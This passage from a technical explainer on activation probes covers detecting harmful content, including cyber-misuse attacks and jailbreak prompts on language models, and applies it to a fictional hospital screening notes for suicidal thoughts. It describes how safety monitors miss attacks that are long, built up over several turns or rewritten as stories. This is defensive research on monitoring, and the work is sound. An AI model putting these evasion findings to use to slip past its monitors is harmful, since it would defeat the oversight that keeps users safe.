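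| Linear, EMA then maximum | 1.7% | 13.5% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Attention in ten-token windows, then maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The long-prompt results follow the pattern of the invented example. The attention probe missed only 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones. Methods that keep a maximum found nearly all the long attacks, but most of them also raised more false alarms. A MultiMax probe with 20 scoring vectors missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts, because it adds up 20 maxima and extra tokens tend to raise every one of them.

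Among the probes in the table that never saw long prompts in training, the windowed attention probe had the best balance between missed attacks and false alarms. AlphaEvolve, an automated program search, also found a good design, which missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts, but the search used feedback from some long prompts, so this result is not a pure test of whether probes trained on short text work on long text.

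The attention probe flagged none of the 812 harmless long prompts, so its problem may have been a misplaced threshold rather than poor ranking, but the published error rates aren't enough to tell. On public datasets where the training and test text came from the same source, ordinary attention probes were as good as any other type, with a median AUROC of 0.98.

The team resampled the results from the 100 starting points to see how often one type of probe would beat another. The windowed probe beat both linear probes every time and the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. It beat the AlphaEvolve design 51% of the time, which is a tie.

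This resampling captures random variation in training but not the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks and 61 harmless conversations. If those counts are right, the windowed probe missed seven attacks (3.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5% to 6%) and wrongly flagged seven harmless conversations (11.5%, with an interval of about 6% to 22%).

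**The overall ranking** is less reliable than the separate error rates. Kramár and colleagues combine nine error rates into one weighted figure, with stated weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The published totals match the individual rates only if missed attacks have a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the windowed probe's error would be about 4.2% instead of 2.6%, and Flash's would be 3.1% instead of 2.0%. The mean probe would also rank clearly below the EMA probe instead of above it.

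The team also writes that one version of the windowed probe outperformed all the language models, but its error in the main table is 2.50%, higher than the 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results better support the claim that the probes came close to these models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A hospital should look at the separate error rates, because Google weighted the combined error for a service in which attacks are very rare and false alarms annoy ordinary users.

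### Why pooling was not enough

Better pooling solved most of the length problem. The windowed probe missed 3% of long attacks, but it missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories. Pooling only combines token scores, so it can't help when no token scores high.

The team also added long prompts to the attention probe's training data, which cut the share of long attacks it missed from 88% to 1.3%. Training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens no longer fitted in the processors' memory. It would cost much less for a hospital with records of 10,000 tokens, so training on whole records may be the simpler solution there.

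Long prompts are a poor substitute for conversations in training. The attention probe trained on them still missed 29% of multi-turn attacks, down from 36%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data. That seems right, but they don't report results for the probes without the 41 conversations, so we can't tell how much those examples contributed.

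Conversations are difficult because the evidence can build up gradually. The attacks in the study began with harmless or ambiguous questions and became malicious over several turns. Similarly, a patient might write that they have given away their dog and, a week later, that they have been saving their tablets. The hospital would need to train the probe on conversations like this, and on harmless ones that mention the same things.

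All these results come from cyber-misuse prompts, and nobody in these studies has shown that the windowed or MultiMax probes work on clinical records. The harmless long prompts were mostly code, which rarely contains anything like a request for an attack. A psychiatric record can contain dozens of old mentions of suicide, along with denials and paragraphs copied from earlier notes. Any one of these could set off a probe that takes the maximum score, so the false positive rate on records could be far above 1.2%. McKenzie and colleagues' medical texts are closer to the hospital's, but none of their test texts was longer than about 4,000 tokens.

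### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade uses the cheap probe on every text and a more expensive classifier on only some of them. The version by Kramár and colleagues has two thresholds:

- At or below the lower threshold, the system does not flag the text.
- Between the two thresholds, a language model decides.
- At or above the upper threshold, the system flags the text.

In one configuration, the windowed probe deferred about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Combining the probe with a language model can outperform either one alone because they make different mistakes.

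If the deferred prompts were of average length, sending 8% of all prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. The reported cost is lower, so the deferred prompts must have been shorter than average or made up less than 8% of the total. An appendix puts the share at about 3% for the same configuration. The team also picked the best point on the cost curve using the test data, and most of the error bars overlap. The saving is convincing, but the improvement in accuracy may not be real.

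In Anthropic's system, when the probe gives an exchange a high score, a larger classifier also scores it before the system decides whether to refuse. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. Based on the two scores combined, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

This arrangement would suit the hospital, where positive notes are rare and checking every high score takes little effort. The hospital could lower the probe's threshold so that 39 of the 40 positive notes and 200 of the 960 negative ones go to a language model. If the model classifies 90% of each group correctly, the cascade would find 35 positive notes and raise 20 false alarms. In the earlier example, the probe alone found 36 positive notes and raised 96 false alarms.

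McKenzie and colleagues also tried a rule that sends the language model the texts with scores nearest the median. It worked on their balanced test sets, where the median fell between the two classes. If only 4% of notes are positive, the median note is an ordinary negative one, so the rule would waste the language model on easy cases.

A cascade cannot recover a text that the probe scores as a confident negative, such as the mean-pooled record in the example. The hospital needs to fix the pooling before it adds a second stage.

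The second stage can also fail on long text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, missed 55% of the long attacks in the Gemini study. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 configurations of language models built to detect unsafe text, using short passages hidden in Wikipedia articles. As the total length grew from about 250 words to 32,000, average sensitivity fell by 50 percentage points, while the share of safe texts that the models classified correctly fell by about one point.

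Chen and colleagues also tested texts filled entirely with copies of the unsafe passage. Sensitivity fell by 18 points, compared with 51 when harmless text surrounded a single copy, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than length. In six models they examined more closely, the unsafe passage's share of attention fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. Dilution can therefore be a problem inside the language model, before any probe combines the scores.

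Splitting the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words and flagging the whole text if any chunk was unsafe helped considerably. When the chunk size was adjusted to the length of the text, the average F1 score of six models on the main benchmark rose from 0.65 to 0.82. The hospital could do the same, or send the language model only the passages the probe scored highest. Either way, each passage should keep its date, its heading and a few sentences on both sides, so that "SI x 2 wks" from an old admission doesn't look current.

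### A length and position test

The design that Chen and colleagues used adapts well to clinical records. The hospital would take, for example, 100 short passages that record current suicidal thoughts and 100 difficult negatives, such as denials and past episodes. It would then place each passage in longer and longer records:

1. Collect filler from real records and have clinicians confirm that it contains no current suicidal thoughts.
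2. Build records of about 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 words around each passage.
3. At each length, place the passage near the start, in the middle and near the end.
4. Score every version with the same probe and threshold, and score the filler on its own.
5. Report sensitivity and the false positive rate separately for every length and position.

This gives 1,200 versions of the positive passages and 1,200 of the negative ones. These 2,400 versions are not independent tests, because they reuse the same 200 passages. Reusing the passages lets the hospital follow a single one and see at what length the probe stops classifying it correctly.

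Combining sensitivity and false positives into one accuracy figure would hide evidence of why the probe fails on longer records. If sensitivity falls as records get longer, the surrounding text is probably diluting the passage's signal. If the probe flags more filler as records get longer, it is probably reacting to stray high scores. Reporting AUROC at each length would also help distinguish poor ranking from a threshold that suits only short notes.

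The position of relevant information matters because models differ in how well they use the middle of a text. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tested how well language models find facts in long documents. ChatGPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% when the fact was exactly halfway through, while Gemini 2.5 Flash found literal facts almost perfectly at every position. Neither result is about probes, and Kramár and colleagues do not break down their long-prompt results by position.

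The filler should come from the kind of record the hospital will scan. Chen and colleagues repeated their test with six models and other kinds of filler, and sensitivity fell by 41 points when the filler was conversations but by 35 when it was computer code. Where possible, the hospital should use the patient's own earlier notes as filler, since a passage about a teenager in an elderly man's record would stand out because it doesn't fit the patient. The hospital should also run the probe on some unaltered long records that clinicians have labelled, because inserted passages can't reproduce cases where the evidence is spread over several notes.

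## Setting a threshold and rechecking it after a model update

A probe's AUROC can hold steady while its old threshold stops working, because AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores. Tsatsos applied harmful-request probes, unchanged, to four new models, each made by further training a probe's original model on a stronger model's reasoning. On a set of harmful prompts and benign prompts that sound harmful, AUROC changed by at most 0.042. But at the same threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts on the original models and 38% to 68% on the new ones.

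Thresholds also fail when the text changes. Tsatsos set a second threshold to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in the training collection, but it caught only 19% to 34% of those in the other set. Part of this gap may arise because the probes had already trained on all 450 prompts in the first collection, and a probe with thousands of weights tends to give its training examples more extreme scores than new ones. The second threshold was evidently very high, since the default of zero caught 59% to 81% of the same harmful prompts in the other set. The fictional hospital should set its threshold on notes that the probe has not trained on.

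Mishra and colleagues found the cut-off that best separated correct from incorrect medical answers in each register. For Llama-3-8B it was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patients' wording, 1.00 on clinical shorthand and 0.04 on slang. Two other models show what happens when the cut-off stays at 0.5. Their published accuracy and F1 scores imply these rates:

| Model and register | AUROC | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
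|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, textbook | 0.768 | 66% | 27% |
| Gemma-3-4B, shorthand | 0.613 | 11% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, textbook | 0.810 | 68% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shorthand | 0.623 | 83% | 75% |

Shorthand lowered the scores in one model and raised them in the other, so nobody could have known which way to move the threshold without seeing scores on shorthand. These figures probably exaggerate how far a single probe's scores move, because the researchers picked the best layer separately for each register. They also chose the best thresholds on the same answers they used for testing.

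### The same error rates at a different prevalence

Even if sensitivity and the false positive rate stay exactly the same, the share of flags that are correct depends on prevalence:

share correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The table applies this to 10,000 notes and a probe with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%:

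| Prevalence | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 94.7% |
| 13.2% | 1,188 | 434 | 73.2% |
| 4% | 360 | 480 | 42.9% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |
| 0.2% | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |

The 13.2% and 0.2% rows use the rates Cotter and colleagues found among psychiatric and orthopaedic patients, respectively. If a probe that works well on the psychiatric ward were used in orthopaedics, 28 of every 29 notes it flagged would be false positives. At a prevalence of 1%, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.9% for half the flags to be correct.

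A test set with a higher share of positives than real use overstates how many of a tool's flags will be correct. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested tools for spotting medical hazards in text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. None was an activation probe. Doctors found a hazard in 8.2% of 2,000 real messages, compared with 65.9% of 41 cases that doctors had scripted. One screening tool caught 85.5% of the hazards in the real messages, but fewer than 10% of its flags were correct. If it had the same error rates on the scripted cases, about 70% of its flags would be correct.

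### Correcting the probabilities

A change in prevalence also makes the probe's probabilities wrong. If the hospital trains on equal numbers of positive and negative notes, or gives the two classes equal total weight, the probabilities suit a prevalence of 50%. The correction is simplest in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which for a logistic-regression probe is just the score w·x + b. Writing π for prevalence,

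new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(π_new/(1 − π_new)) − ln(π_old/(1 − π_old))

When the base rate changes from 50% to 1%, the adjustment to the log-odds is ln(0.01/0.99) − ln(1), or about −4.6. A note with an old probability of 90% has log-odds of 2.2. The correction lowers them to −2.4, a probability of 8%. A note would need an old probability of 99% to have a corrected probability of 50%.

The hospital can make this correction by subtracting 4.6 from the constant b. The ranking stays the same, and if the hospital also lowers the threshold by 4.6, the probe flags the same notes.

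The correction assumes that the old probabilities were accurate at the old prevalence and that only the prevalence has changed, not what the notes in each class look like. The second assumption would probably fail if the hospital moved its probe from the crisis team to orthopaedics, where a positive note might contain one passing remark instead of a full risk assessment. The hospital would then need labelled orthopaedic notes.

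### Measuring and improving calibration

The usual measure of how far a probe's probabilities are from the observed frequencies is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the notes into bins by predicted probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed share of positives, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of notes:

ECE = Σ (notes in bin / all notes) × |observed share − average prediction|

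Suppose the average prediction is 10% for 80 notes, of which 5% are positive, and 90% for another 20 notes, of which 60% are positive. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10.

A low ECE doesn't make a probe useful. If 4% of notes are positive, a probe that gave every note a probability of 4% would have an ECE of zero and detect nothing. When positives are rare, easy negatives also dominate the average, so the hospital should check the bins near its threshold separately.

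Two common methods adjust the probabilities after training, using labelled notes that the probe has not seen. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the probe's score s:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A·s + B)))

A stretches or compresses the scores, and B shifts them all up or down. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that can rise but never fall as the score increases. It can correct more kinds of distortion, but it needs more data because it must estimate many more values.

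Mishra and colleagues tried both methods on their medical questions, fitting them on half of the held-out answers and testing on the other half. The ECE, averaged over four models and four registers, was 0.341 for the raw probabilities, 0.135 after Platt scaling and 0.234 after isotonic regression. Only one of the 16 combinations got below 0.05, a common standard for good calibration.

The probes may be better calibrated after Platt scaling than this suggests. Each test half contained only 100 answers, or ten per bin if the predictions are spread evenly. With so few answers, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.10 by chance. The raw ECE of 0.341 is too large for chance alone to explain.

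The researchers suggest that isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling because it overfitted the small sample. But with the same number of answers, it did almost as well on textbook prose (0.094 against 0.086) and fell behind in the other registers, such as patients' wording (0.318 against 0.151). This pattern would make sense if the researchers fitted both methods only on textbook answers and then applied them to every register, which their description allows. The hospital should fit its calibration on notes written in the style the probe will read.

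Calibration can't fix a wrong ranking. For one question about statistics, the Llama probe gave the wrong answer a probability of 1.000 and the correct answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less confident but still rank the wrong answer higher.

An alternative is to aim for good calibration when training the probe. *Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs* (Berkowitz, Kivelson and colleagues, 2025) introduces PING, a method that trains small classifiers on the activations of a frozen model. On general and medical exam questions, PING matched or exceeded the accuracy of the model's generated answers and reduced ECE by up to 96%. That reduction seems to be relative to the generated answers, not to an ordinary probe after Platt scaling.

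Mishra and colleagues describe PING as training for prediction and calibration together, but the documentation for the public software, Tatonetti Lab's *Pingkit*, mentions no separate calibration penalty. Pingkit offers two kinds of small neural network, not linear probes, and limits the size of each network according to the number of training examples. In its worked example, training stops when validation loss stops improving. Limiting size and stopping early both reduce overfitting, a common cause of overconfidence. The approach is promising, but a probe that is well calibrated on exam questions could still be badly calibrated on clinical shorthand such as "SI x 2 wks, no plan".

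### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The right threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a note has a calibrated probability p of being positive, flagging it is worthwhile when p × (cost of a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). The threshold is therefore

p = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If the hospital's clinicians judge a miss to be 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the probe should flag every note whose probability of describing suicidal thoughts is above 1/51, or about 2%. A default threshold of 50% weights the two errors equally, which is hard to defend when a miss means overlooking suicidal thoughts.

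If the hospital doesn't trust the probabilities, it can count the errors at several thresholds on labelled validation notes and add up the costs. This invented example has 40 positive and 960 negative notes, and counts each false alarm as one unit:

| Threshold | Positive notes flagged | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts as 10 | Cost if a miss counts as 20 | Cost if a miss counts as 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
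| Low | 39 | 200 | 210 | 220 | 250 |
| Middle | 36 | 96 | 136 | 176 | 296 |
| High | 30 | 30 | 130 | 230 | 530 |

Each threshold is the best choice under one of the three assumptions. Few clinicians could say whether a miss is 20 or 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so a more concrete question may help. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds three more positive notes and adds 104 false alarms, or about 35 for each extra positive note. Clinicians can say whether finding one more patient is worth reading about 35 more notes, and whether they have time to read them.

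Another approach is to set a minimum sensitivity, but a hospital that does this should also set a maximum number of flags. Basu and colleagues report that two of their configurations met a target of at least 80% sensitivity with clinicians reviewing the flags. The first caught 85.5% of hazards but flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages. Picking 729 messages at random would have caught about 73%. The second caught 93.9% and flagged 878 of every 1,000, when random picking would have caught 88%.

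Their procedure for setting thresholds is worth copying, though. They chose the thresholds and fitted Platt scaling on 710 validation messages, then froze both before testing on the other 2,000. They used the Wilson method for their 95% intervals, which works better than the usual textbook formula when a proportion is close to 0 or 1. The first configuration caught 141 of 165 hazards, which gives an interval of about 79% to 90%, so its true sensitivity could be slightly below the 80% target.

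The miss rate needs a confidence interval even when the probe misses nothing in the test. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in 100 positive notes is (1 − m)^100. This is still 5% when m is about 3%, so the probe could have a true miss rate of about 3%. As a rule of thumb, the upper 95% limit on the miss rate after zero misses in n positive notes is 3/n. With only 40 positive notes, the limit would be about 7%. These calculations treat the notes as independent, but several notes from one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients.

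### When a successor replaces the model

A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, and any change to the model can shift those activations. Tsatsos tested how much this matters when a developer releases a successor to the same base model. For each of four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the study compared the developer's chat model with a reasoning model trained on text from DeepSeek-R1.

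Tsatsos found that the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35° between each base model and its successor. Yet on prompts like those used in training, the old probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

If both classes form round clouds of equal size, a rotation by an angle θ shrinks the gap between their average scores to cos θ of its original size. For a 35° rotation, that is 0.82, which would lower a probe's AUROC from 0.93 to about 0.89. The old probes generally did better than this on the reasoning models, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's score. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC, so a hospital can't measure the angle instead of retesting the probe.

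Comparing the old probe's results before and after the update makes reuse look slightly better than it is, because the successors were easier to probe than the base models. New probes trained on the successors beat the old ones by 0.006 to 0.033. Tsatsos also gave every model plain text without its usual chat format, which is not how a hospital would normally run a chat model.

### Fine-tuning and quantisation

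Smaller updates can do more damage. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four concepts on two models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then updated the models and tested the old probes. Some updates were quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Others were LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model. The table gives the share of 2,520 test results in which the probe got substantially worse:

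| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the model's weights | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning is convincing, but the exact percentages are less certain than 2,520 results suggest, because each combination of model, concept and update produced 30 of those results, from six layers and five nearly identical training sets. Only 56 of these combinations involved fine-tuning, and many of those are near-duplicates because merging the LoRA weights made almost no difference.

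The effect of an update also depended on the concept. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of results for the personal-information probe, but in only 8% for the probe that separates unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the activations that the personal-information probe used. A hospital that fine-tunes its model on psychiatric notes might have the same problem. However, fine-tuning on safety and refusals did little harm to the unsafe-request probe, so training a model on a related task does not always damage a probe.

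AUROC also understated some of the losses. For high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. The sensitivity figure is imprecise because a 1% false positive rate corresponds to only one or two of the roughly 150 negative test prompts.

Oddly, light fine-tuning often hurt Duan's probes, while heavy retraining barely affected Tsatsos's. One possible reason, which nobody has tested directly, is that Duan used a single token at the end of the prompt and six fixed layers, while Tsatsos averaged eight tokens and chose good layers. David and colleagues found that single-token probes were also more sensitive to typing errors.

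Fine-tuning usually preserved the information that the probes need. In 42 cases that Duan checked, new probes trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by running the old and new models on the same texts, fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and giving the mapped activations to the old probe. This raised the AUROC above 0.70, Duan's standard for a repair, in all 111 cases that needed one. That standard is lenient, but for harmful requests and personal information the typical AUROC returned to about its original level. Restoring the AUROC doesn't guarantee that the old threshold still works.

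### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

Activations in models from different developers can have different numbers of dimensions, so an old probe may not fit the new model. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between six models from four families. For each pair, they ran both models on 600 unlabelled sentences, found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe's direction.

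On three of the four main tasks, transferred difference-of-means probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the margin over guessing achieved by the same kind of probe trained directly on the new model. On the fourth task, which was about the truth of statements, they kept 86%. More flexible maps matched the activations on the sentences more closely but transferred the probes less well. Logistic regression probes lost more in the transfer than difference-of-means probes. At a 5% false positive rate on safe prompts with alarming words, transferred difference-of-means probes caught 81% of unsafe prompts, while transferred logistic regression probes caught 51%.

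The threshold again depended on the text. When Alpman and Altun set it to flag 5% of benign prompts from a different dataset, the transferred probes flagged 31% of these safe prompts. Probes trained directly on the new model flagged 27%, so most of the increase came from the change of text, not the change of model. Setting the threshold on half of the safe prompts brought false alarms on the other half back to 5%. The researchers acknowledge that this would happen with any probe, because the two halves are random samples from the same source. With 125 prompts in each half, chance also pushed the measured false-alarm rate above 10% in about one split in twenty.

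This method needs only negative examples, which a hospital has plenty of, but someone must confirm that they are negative. Suppose the staff aimed for a 5% false positive rate by setting the threshold to flag the top 50 of 1,000 unlabelled notes, 40 of which were positive. If the probe ranked the notes well, most of those 50 would be real positives. The actual false positive rate would then be about 1%, and the probe would miss patients that the hospital had meant to catch.

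Alpman and Altun recommend transfer mainly when the original labelled texts are no longer available. The fictional hospital still has its notes, and their labels still apply when the model changes. The hospital can run the notes through the new model and train a new probe, which takes computing time but no new labelling.

### What to recheck after a change

The amount of work depends on the change:

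| Change | Reason for concern | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New hardware, same model | Mishra and colleagues found that AUROC can shift by about 0.02 | Compare scores on a fixed set of notes |
| Quantisation | Large drops are rare but do occur | Compare scores, then check the error rates |
| Fine-tuning | Large drops are common | Do the full recheck and expect to retrain |
| Successor to the same model | Ranking may survive while the threshold fails | Do the full recheck and set a new threshold |
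| Model from another family | The activations have no common coordinates | Train a new probe |
| System prompt or chat format | The text before a note can change every activation in the note | Do the full recheck |

A system prompt is the standing instruction that a model receives before each text. None of these studies measured how editing the system prompt affects a probe. A hospital could easily overlook such an edit because the model itself stays the same.

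For the full recheck, the hospital needs labelled notes that it has kept out of training, including denials, past episodes and empty headings, and a record of the old probe's score for each one. It should then:

1. Run the same notes through the new setup with the old probe and threshold.
2. Count the notes that cross the threshold in each direction. The probe might flag 36 of 40 positive notes both before and after the update but miss different patients.
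3. Compare AUROC, sensitivity, the false positive rate and calibration with the old values, giving an interval for each and separate rates for each kind of negative.
4. If the ranking has held but the error rates have moved, fit a new calibration and threshold. If the ranking has got worse, train a new probe on the new activations.
5. Test the adjusted probe on notes that played no part in the adjustment.
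6. Record the exact model version, number format, chat format, system prompt, layer, pooling method and threshold, so that the next change is easy to notice.

The hospital should keep the old model running for the probe until the new setup passes, even if it already uses the new one for other tasks.

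## Changing the probe or its training data after a failed test

A new threshold can't repair a probe that ranks notes badly. Either the probe or its training data has to change, and the right change depends on what the failed test showed:

| What the test showed | What to change | Fresh notes that must confirm the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The probe fails on one kind of text | Add labelled examples of that text | New patients from the same source, and a clinic that contributed nothing |
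| The score follows a form or phrase | Break the link in the training data | Notes from another clinic in which the link is absent or reversed |
| A probe that reads other tokens does much better | The reading position or the pooling | Untouched notes of every length the probe will meet |
| Each clinic's own probe works there but not elsewhere | Learn a shared direction, or keep separate probes | A left-out clinic with enough notes of both labels |

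### A missing kind of text

Suppose the fictional hospital's probe works on crisis notes but misses patients in the emergency department, where nurses write in a shorthand that wasn't in its training data. The obvious fix is to label some emergency notes and retrain the probe. Mixing registers in training slightly improved the medical correctness probes, and 32 real examples from the target setting noticeably improved the high-stakes probes.

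Labelled text from the right setting can take a probe a long way. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, used sentences from company reports and news articles. Experts had labelled 2,000 sentences for each of three topics: environmental, social and governance matters. For each topic, the researchers trained a linear probe on nearly every layer of a frozen language model and a second classifier to combine the layers' scores. They compared the result with published figures for classifiers that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same dataset, which means training the weights of the language model itself. The table gives the best accuracy of each type:

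| Classifier | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | 95.7% | 93.4% | 89.7% |
| Linear probe | 95.1% | 92.2% | 86.4% |
| Logistic regression on text embeddings | 94.3% | 92.5% | 83.6% |
| Word counts | 88.3% | 86.5% | 85.6% |

The probes came within 0.6, 1.2 and 3.3 percentage points of the fine-tuned classifiers. With only 250 labelled training sentences, they matched the accuracy of the models' own yes-or-no answers in 11 of 12 combinations of model and topic.

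These figures slightly overstate the probes' accuracy, because Hazenoot and colleagues chose the prompt wording partly by its accuracy on the same 2,000 sentences. The methods that need less computing also came close on some topics. An embedding model, which turns each sentence into a single list of numbers, did slightly better than the probes on social matters, and word counts came within a point of them on governance. Because the training and test sentences came from the same dataset, the study doesn't show how well a probe trained on the hospital's emergency notes would work at another clinic.

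The training data can also lack some combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) considers a model that represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Different combinations of concepts can then produce the same activation, and a linear probe trained on examples of A with B and B with C can fail on A with C. The hospital may have notes that record current suicidal thoughts and an old overdose, and others that record an old overdose and a bereavement, but none that record both current suicidal thoughts and a bereavement. It should look for such gaps before it labels more notes like those it already has.

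### A spurious feature

If the probe's score follows the crisis form, adding more notes with the same link between form and label won't help. Training on pairs of notes that differ only in the form can break that link. Reweighting the existing data or deleting suspicious directions is unlikely to help much, since none of Fomin's seven fixes improved accuracy much on held-out datasets.

Another idea is to use an SAE probe, which takes the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as input instead of the raw activation, as one of Fomin's probes did. People can often work out what a feature responds to, such as question marks or personal names. A probe limited to a few such features might be less likely to learn quirks of layout. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether this works.

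*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, using 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. For each dataset, the researchers picked whichever of five ordinary methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, had the best validation AUROC, then tested it. When they repeated this with SAE probes added to the choices, they picked an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and the average test result got slightly worse. SAE probes also gave no advantage when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were corrupted. On eight datasets with altered test text, such as text in a different language, logistic regression generalised better than SAE probes on the whole.

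Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards. The test prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on them. SAE probes with about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on the new ones. The SAE also seemed to lose relevant information. Linear probes trained on activations rebuilt from its features had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than probes trained on the original activations.

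Differences in training and scoring may explain why Smith and colleagues at DeepMind reached an AUROC of 0.999 while Wang and colleagues found failures, even though both groups trained on harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. The DeepMind team first removed several formatting differences between the two collections. It also trained on difficult cases, such as a harmless request to count the words in a harmful prompt. AUROC doesn't depend on where the threshold is set, and a misplaced threshold probably caused part of the trouble for Wang and colleagues. The DeepMind test may also have been easier than it sounds. The team describes adding jailbreaks to the harmful prompts only, so a probe that recognised jailbreaks in general would have classified those prompts correctly.

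Results were mixed for a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one set of questions about short passages and tested them on four others. On familiar data, the linear probe was about 90% accurate and the best single SAE feature about 80%. On unfamiliar data, a few features matched or beat the linear probe, while others failed. Several of the new datasets had features that worked well, but choosing features using the original data did not find them.

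The main report in favour of SAE probes comes from the companies that built and use them. Staff at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, and Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wrote *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. It describes a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agent. For privacy reasons, the companies trained the probes only on synthetic messages, then tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. SAE probes found more of the personal data in the real messages than probes on raw activations did, and Rakuten put them into use.

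| Study | Concept and change of text | Measure | Better on the new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Eight varied concepts; altered language, names or difficulty | AUROC | Ordinary probe, in most cases |
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful intent; new datasets and jailbreaks | AUROC | Ordinary probe |
| Heindrich and colleagues | Answerable questions; new kinds of question | Accuracy | Neither consistently |
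| Goodfire | Personal data, token by token; synthetic to real messages | Sensitivity | SAE probe |

These results may not conflict. Finding a phone number means labelling individual tokens, whereas the DeepMind task needed one judgment about a whole prompt. Language could also matter, because Goodfire found no advantage for SAE probes on English-only synthetic data. The baselines differed too, as Goodfire's best SAE probe and best ordinary probe used two different kinds of decision-tree classifier, neither of them linear. Sensitivity depends on a threshold, so the ordinary probes may have ranked the real tokens well but scored them all too low. F1, which Goodfire also plots, depends on a threshold too.

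This sort of advantage has disappeared before when compared with a stronger baseline. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, by the team behind the 113-dataset comparison, describes how promising SAE results repeatedly misled the team but disappeared once it put more effort into ordinary methods. Goodfire did include one strong baseline, a fine-tuned DeBERTa (a much smaller language model). It equalled the SAE probes when scoring required exact matches and beat them when partial matches counted.

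SAE features can also become less reliable when the language changes. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), features for toxic text that researchers had found using English text worked well in Russian and French but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic.

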